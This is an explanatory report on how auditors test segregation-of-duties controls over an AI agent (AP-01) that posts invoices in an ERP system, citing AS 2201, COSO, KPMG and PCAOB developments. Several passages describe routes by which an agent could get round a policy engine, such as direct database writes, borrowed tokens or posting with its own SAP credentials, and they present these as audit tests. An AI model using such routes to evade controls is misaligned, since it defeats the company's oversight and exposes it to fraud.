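A deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control doesn't let employees prevent or detect misstatements in time. The deficiency is a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement won't be prevented or detected in time. A significant deficiency is less severe but still deserves the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting. Even one material weakness requires the auditor to issue an adverse opinion, reporting that the company's internal control is not effective.

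Auditors judge a deficiency's severity by how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be. Under AS 2201, the factors that affect size include the total value of the transactions exposed to the deficiency and the volume of activity. The same conflict can therefore be more severe when an agent has it, if the agent processes more transactions than a person would.

Suppose that invoices average $4,000, that an error of $10 million would be material, and that nothing else limits the conflict between changing vendor records and posting invoices.

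| | Clerk | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices posted in a year | 10,080 | 126,000 |
| Total value | $40 million | $504 million |
| False invoices needed to reach $10 million | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Share of the year's invoices | 25% | 2% |

A clerk would have to falsify a quarter of the year's invoices, which colleagues would probably notice, while the agent would have to falsify only 2%. Even if a company has tolerated a conflict in its clerks for years, its auditor may not accept the same conflict in an agent.

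Before deciding that a deficiency is a material weakness, the auditor considers compensating controls, which limit the harm in some other way. The company's mitigating controls may qualify, but only if they are precise enough to prevent or detect a material misstatement. Suppose the finance department compares the agent's monthly invoice total of $42 million with the budget and investigates differences above 2%. False invoices worth up to $840,000 a month, or $10.08 million a year, could go undetected. That is slightly more than the material amount, so the review isn't precise enough. Checking every invoice where the agent had also changed the vendor's record would be much more precise.

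Under the standard, a company with too few accounting employees to segregate duties may use alternative controls, and the auditor should evaluate whether those controls work. The two-person office where Ana both creates and pays vendors can therefore pass its audit.

Public filings are a poor guide to how often auditors encounter segregation-of-duties conflicts. Companies have to disclose material weaknesses, but a conflict with a working compensating control usually doesn't appear in a filing. Several lesser deficiencies can also combine into one material weakness, so a count of filings that mention segregation of duties would include cases where it was only part of the problem.

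### What auditors do with a conflict in an access report

When an access risk analysis reports a conflict on AP-01's account, the auditor must first decide whether to trust the report. It should come from the live system and use a rule set that includes the interfaces the agent can call. The auditor then decides whether the conflict could affect the financial statements and looks for compensating controls to test.

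Auditors and companies often also check whether anyone used the conflicting access, as in Bowman and Scaramucci's example. AS 2201 doesn't describe this check, and three of its provisions limit what the result can prove:

- The severity of a deficiency doesn't depend on whether a misstatement occurred.
- An auditor can't infer that a control works from the fact that other tests found no misstatements.
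- The auditor's own procedures are not part of the company's internal control.

Finding that nobody used the access reassures the auditor about this year's accounts, but the deficiency remains because somebody could still use it. The check carries more weight if the company runs it. A company that compares vendor changes with invoices every month, follows up on each match and keeps the results has a detective control that the auditor can test like any other.

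The check will also find more cases when the user is an agent. If AP-01 changed the vendor's record before posting 1% of its invoices, there would be 1,260 such invoices in a year, worth about $5 million. The auditor could examine a sample to see whether the money went to real suppliers, but that would not make the access acceptable for the following year.

### An audit of one transaction rule

Suppose the company leaves both permissions with AP-01 and relies on the policy engine to apply the 90-day rule and its mirror rule. An auditor would have to answer five questions before relying on these rules.

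#### Does the rule meet its objective?

AS 2201 defines a control objective as a specific target against which to evaluate a control. A company might set the objective that no invoice is paid if the party that handled it also set the vendor's bank details, unless someone else has confirmed those details. The auditor then looks for sequences of actions that comply with the segregation-of-duties rule but fail to meet the objective.

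The 90-day policy let AP-01 post vendor 20417's invoice in December, although nobody had confirmed the bank details that the agent entered in September. This is a deficiency in design because the rule operated as written.

The auditor would also ask who counts as a party, since a rule that matches agent accounts lets Ana perform both conflicting duties through two agents. The standard tells auditors to consider fraud and management override when they choose controls to test, so they have a reason to look for this, but they have to work out for themselves how to attribute an agent's actions.

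#### Who can change it?

Auditors test changes to a segregation-of-duties rule as part of IT general controls. They get a list of everyone who can edit the rule and a log of every change during the year, and check that someone with authority approved each change before it took effect. The list and log should come from the system, because records that the policy team typed up could omit a change.

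The same test has to cover the data the rule relies on. Someone can defeat the rule without editing it by reassigning an agent's owner, adding an exception, or adding a tool that the engine allows but doesn't recognize as one that changes vendor records. An agent that writes software for the company might also have some of these permissions.

The engine is a separate program, so a new version of the language model doesn't change the rule. The auditor can therefore keep the earlier test result, which helps when the company replaces its model several times a year. But the new model may make different calls, and AS 2201 lists changes in the volume or nature of transactions among the things that can make a control riskier.

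#### Is the record of earlier actions complete?

The engine can match an invoice only with vendor changes in its history. To test the history, the auditor can export every change of bank details from SAP and compare the two. If SAP shows 800 changes during the year and the history has 788, at least 12 changes are missing, and the engine cannot match invoices with them.

The auditor would trace the 12 missing changes. Perhaps employees made nine of them on a screen, and AP-01 made the other three through an interface that bypasses the gateway. Those three are more serious, because the engine would have allowed AP-01 to post invoices for the same vendors. The nine matter if AP-01's owner made any of them and the rule treats an agent and its owner as one party.

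The comparison also depends on SAP's list being complete. An agent that writes directly to the database could change a bank account without going through SAP's programs, which normally record the old and new values. If a company allows this, the auditor would also need the database's own log.

#### Do a permitted call and a refused call behave as designed?

Auditors often test one case of each outcome for an automated control, on the reasoning that software treats identical cases identically. The standard doesn't prescribe the number. For this rule, a test with dummy vendors might look like this:

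1. AP-01 changes the bank details of test vendor A. The engine should allow it.
2. AP-01 posts an invoice for test vendor B, which it has never changed. The engine should allow it.
3. AP-01 posts an invoice for test vendor A. The engine should refuse it, and SAP should contain no such invoice.

To test whether the engine blocks a prohibited call, the auditor should send the call to the engine under the agent's identity instead of asking the agent to make it. If the auditor asks the agent to post an invoice and nothing happens, the model may have declined, and the test hasn't shown whether the engine would have stopped the call.

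Two more tests are easy to add. The auditor can repeat the refused call in a test system with the engine switched off, to see whether calls then go straight to SAP. The auditor can also try to bypass the engine by posting the invoice with AP-01's SAP credentials. If either attempt succeeds, the rule stops only the calls that go through the engine.

#### Were the exceptions approved?

A person approves each exception, so this part is a manual control, and the auditor needs more than one example. If the company granted 24 exceptions during the year, the auditor can check them all. For each one, the auditor would look at who requested it, who approved it, when it ended and whether anyone reviewed the calls it allowed. For EX-031, the emergency exception for AP-01, that means checking that Ana didn't approve her own request and that Carla completed her review.

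Held calls are more numerous, so the auditor would sample them. A sample of 25 would have about a 93% chance of including at least one improper approval if 10% of the approvals were improper, and about a 40% chance if 2% were. Under AS 2201, a control can be effective despite an occasional deviation. But if the one improper approval in a sample released a large payment to a vendor whose details nobody had confirmed, the auditor would want to know how it happened before accepting the rest.

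#### Which steps come from the standard

The table separates the requirements and principles in AS 2201 from what an auditor would have to infer for an agent.

| Question | In the standard | Inferred for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule meet its objective? | Test the design against the control objective, with fraud in mind | Who counts as one party, and when a restriction may end |
| Who can change it? | Consider general controls over program changes and access | Owner lists, tool mappings and exceptions need the same protection as the rule |
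| Is the history complete? | Automated controls may depend on other data | Compare the engine's history with SAP's change records |
| Do test cases behave as designed? | Performing the control again gives the strongest evidence | Test one case of each outcome, and send the call without involving the model |
| Were exceptions approved? | Whoever performs a control needs authority and competence | An agent's owner can't approve its exceptions |

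The auditor must also consider how long the rule has been in force. An opinion on internal control applies to one date, usually the end of the company's financial year, but the control must have worked for long enough before then for the auditor to test it. If the company starts enforcing its rule on October 1, three months may be enough for an opinion as of December 31. Auditors also use controls to reduce their other work on the year's accounts, but only for the period when the control worked, so they couldn't rely on the rule for the invoices AP-01 posted from January to September. A trial in which the engine only logged conflicts wouldn't count as preventive operation, though if someone reviewed the log, that might count as a detective control.

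### When a vendor runs part of the control

Companies rarely run every control themselves. For controls run by a service provider, many rely on a SOC 1 report, in which an auditor hired by the provider gives an opinion on the controls that matter to customers' accounts. AS 2201 accepts the report as evidence that the controls worked only if it includes tests of their operation, not just a description of their design. The company's auditor also considers which systems and period the report covers.

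A vendor's SOC 1 report may not cover a control on agents because the vendor added the control after the report period ended. Suppose a company uses a gateway that its ERP vendor runs to keep agents within their assigned access. The report covers the year to September 30, the vendor adds a check on tool calls in November, and the company's financial year ends on December 31. The report can't contain evidence about that check, so the company or its auditor has to test it some other way.

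KPMG warns that standard SOC 1 reports may not address all the risks when vendors embed agents in their ERP systems. It suggests that companies check whether a report has control objectives written for agents or only includes agents under the objectives for the whole ERP system. In the second case, the company has to assess whether those objectives are adequate. For example, a test showing that only authorized employees can post invoices may not cover an agent that posts them with a borrowed token.

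SOC 1 reports also list controls that the customer must perform for the vendor's controls to work. KPMG expects companies to rely on these customer controls more as vendors build AI into their processes, and it expects people to perform them. The auditor therefore has to check the customer's controls too. If the vendor's controls depend on the customer reviewing each agent's roles every quarter and nobody has done so, a favorable report on the vendor is of little use. KPMG also advises customers to get reports from the vendor's significant suppliers, which for an agent might include the company that runs the language model.

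Certificates of a vendor's AI governance are weaker evidence. In KPMG's view, they can help a company assess risk but generally don't address the points in a process where financial errors arise. Even a good report on a hosted policy engine would cover how the engine runs, so the company would still have to prove that its own rules are right.

### What the guidance on AI adds

Auditors have to judge a company's controls by the same framework that management uses, usually the 2013 framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). In February 2026, COSO applied that framework to generative AI, including agents, in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*. This publication comes closest to addressing conflict rules for agents, but it doesn't cover them. It leaves out established guidance on segregation of duties in ERP systems, which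 COSO says remains necessary, and software that follows predefined rules, which COSO doesn't consider AI. A transaction rule in a policy engine falls under both exclusions.

COSO's guidance lists routing rules that create segregation-of-duties violations as a key risk in workflows where agents coordinate several steps. It recommends simulating routing changes before using them, requiring several people to approve them, and auditing the results. For example, an orchestrator that used to send vendor changes and invoices to different agents might start sending both to AP-01 because that is faster. A simulation should reveal the conflict before it affects real payments.

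COSO's suggested metrics include the number of segregation-of-duties conflicts in such workflows, but COSO doesn't explain how to count them. A company would need to link the steps different agents take on the same vendor, as a history-based rule does. A company that doesn't want to refuse calls could still get the count by running the rule in logging mode.

COSO is more specific about when a company depends on AI for a financial control. Reliance occurs when management uses an AI system's output as part of the evidence that the control is well designed or works. The mitigating control for AP-01 can fall on either side of the line:

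- A language model compares the month's vendor changes with the invoices, and Carla signs off on the basis of its summary. Management is relying on AI.
- The model suggests matches, and Carla repeats the comparison for a sample and documents her conclusion. Management is not relying on AI.

In the first case, the company needs the same standard of evidence as for any other financial control, including records of the prompt, configuration and model version, a clear reason for the sample size, and proof of how it resolved exceptions. COSO says that evidence expectations may be proportionately lower in the second case. A fixed database query would avoid the question altogether and is probably the better choice when the task is only to match vendor numbers.

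COSO also expects the definition of a control failure to change, because generative AI doesn't always give the same output. It describes tolerances for measures such as accuracy and data leakage, in place of a simple pass or fail. A conflict rule doesn't need tolerances, because even one call that the engine wrongly allows is a fault to investigate. Tolerances make more sense for the agent's own judgments, such as whether an invoice matches its order.

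Deloitte reads the guidance similarly but more cautiously. *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) treats it as an extension of the 2013 framework and warns against using it as a rulebook. Deloitte advises management to coordinate early with its internal and external auditors on what counts as sufficient evidence. This is good advice for transaction rules in particular, because a company that logs only refused calls may learn at the end of the year that the auditor also wanted the allowed ones, when it can no longer recreate them.

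The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ) represents firms that audit public companies. Its *Audit Committee Insights* (August 2026), which draws on publications by PwC and EY, warns that "invisible AI" in everyday tools such as ERP systems can influence financial reporting without anyone noticing. It suggests that audit committees ask how management identifies places where AI or redesigned workflows may be weakening segregation of duties, but it doesn't describe a good answer.

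For companies that want more detail, the CAQ recommends *AI Framework: Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, released in 2026 by Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of finance executives. According to FEI, corporate controllers and chief accounting officers from Fortune 100 and other large public companies wrote it, so it reflects the views of the people whose controls auditors test. FEI says companies are putting AI into financial reporting without established ways to decide which tools fall under the control requirements or to validate their output. The framework is based on principles so that it stays applicable as the technology changes, which makes it more useful for deciding whether AP-01 belongs in the audit than for deciding how to test one rule about vendor numbers.

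AS 2201 doesn't describe a conflict rule that software applies to each of an agent's transactions, and neither do COSO's guidance or the publications from KPMG, Deloitte and the CAQ. An auditor can accept such a rule under the existing standard but has no published test procedure to follow, so two audit firms could reasonably ask the same company for different evidence.

### What the PCAOB may change

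By mid-2026, the PCAOB's work on AI had not moved beyond research. That spring it asked for comments on its strategic priorities. Board member George Botic specifically invited views on updating the auditing standards for the growing use of AI in financial reporting and audits, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities* (2026). Dozens of letters put AI and private equity's investment in accounting firms at the top of the list, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

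Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026) describes a PCAOB research project on the technology that auditors and preparers use. Preparers are the companies that produce the accounts, so the project could cover a company's AI agents as well as the auditor's own software. Thomson Reuters reported that the project aims to assess whether guidance or changes to the standards are needed, and it has no fixed timeline.

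In June, the PCAOB asked for public comments on its standard-setting and research agendas for the first time, due by August 7. Thomson Reuters reported that the possible projects included data and technology, with AI as a "critical emerging issue." On October 2, CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reported that the board had updated its agendas that week. These agendas don't change what auditors have to do. The amendments to AS 2201 that take effect on December 15 revise a paragraph on planning and add a new one at the end, but they don't change the paragraphs on testing controls and evaluating deficiencies.

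Other plans may affect auditors sooner. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants a formal process for the board's chief auditor to give guidance on complex or novel auditing issues. An audit firm unsure how to treat a client's transaction rules could use that process without waiting for a new standard. PCAOB's *All About Updates* (2026) announced a November 19 meeting to consider adopting a strategic plan for 2026 to 2030.

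On November 10, the PCAOB announced five specialized enforcement units, including a Super Intelligence Unit (Ceresney, June and Flinn, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*, 2026). The name probably refers to AI in general, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) now uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" to follow an executive order (National Law Review, *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*, 2026). If the unit brings cases about audits that involve AI, auditors may learn from them what the PCAOB expects before any standard changes.

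The number of companies that need this audit may also shrink, because the SEC has proposed changing its categories of public companies, with a threshold of $2 billion for the value of shares in public hands. The CAQ's Audit Committee Council called the increase too broad and defended the auditor's opinion on internal control as an important protection for investors. Managers at exempt companies would still have to decide for themselves whether their conflict rules work, but no outside auditor would have to test those rules for an opinion on internal control.

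The American Institute of CPAs sets different auditing standards for private companies. Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects* reports that the institute's standards board is considering whether guidance is needed to encourage auditors to use generative and agentic AI appropriately. Such guidance would mainly cover auditors' own tools and would not tell them how to test a client's agent.

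### Whether companies can produce the evidence

An auditor can test a transaction rule only if the company can show what its agents did. Many of the 286 decision-makers in IT, compliance and security whom Pathlock (2026) surveyed in May said their organizations couldn't. Pathlock sells software that monitors agents' transactions, so it benefits if companies worry about this.

| Finding | Share of organizations |
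|---|---|
| Allow agents to create and modify business records | 38% |
| Allow agents to approve transactions | 28% |
| Allow agents to access backend databases directly | 25% |
| Cannot verify the actions agents execute across business systems | 52% |
| Cannot trace agents' activity from end to end across systems | 48% |
| Could investigate a questionable action in real time | 13% |
| Could complete an investigation within hours | 18% |
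| Could not reliably investigate at all | 22% |

If the 286 respondents were a random sample, the 52% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The press release doesn't say how Pathlock chose them, and people who answer a survey on governing AI may be more worried about it than others. It's also unclear whether "cannot verify" means that an organization can verify nothing or only that it can't verify everything. North America accounted for 57% of respondents, but the release doesn't say how many work for public companies, which need this audit.

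Only 13% could investigate in real time, but this matters little for an audit. Under AS 2201, auditors assess whether a company prevents or detects misstatements on a timely basis, and finding a false invoice within a few days is usually early enough if the company hasn't yet paid it. The 22% who couldn't reliably investigate have a bigger problem, because their auditors may be unable to establish what happened even months later. The direct database access is also worrying, since it lets an agent bypass both the policy engine and the ERP system's checks.

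A company can test its own records before the auditor does. It could pick 25 invoices that an agent posted last quarter and ask staff to produce, for each one, the engine's decision, the rule version in force, the name of the person responsible for the step, and every earlier change to that vendor's record. If the records are complete for all 25, the company can be about 95% confident that they are incomplete for no more than 11% of the agent's invoices. If several are incomplete, it would be better to take one of the two permissions away from the agent until the records improve, since the auditor can test that separation with the access report.
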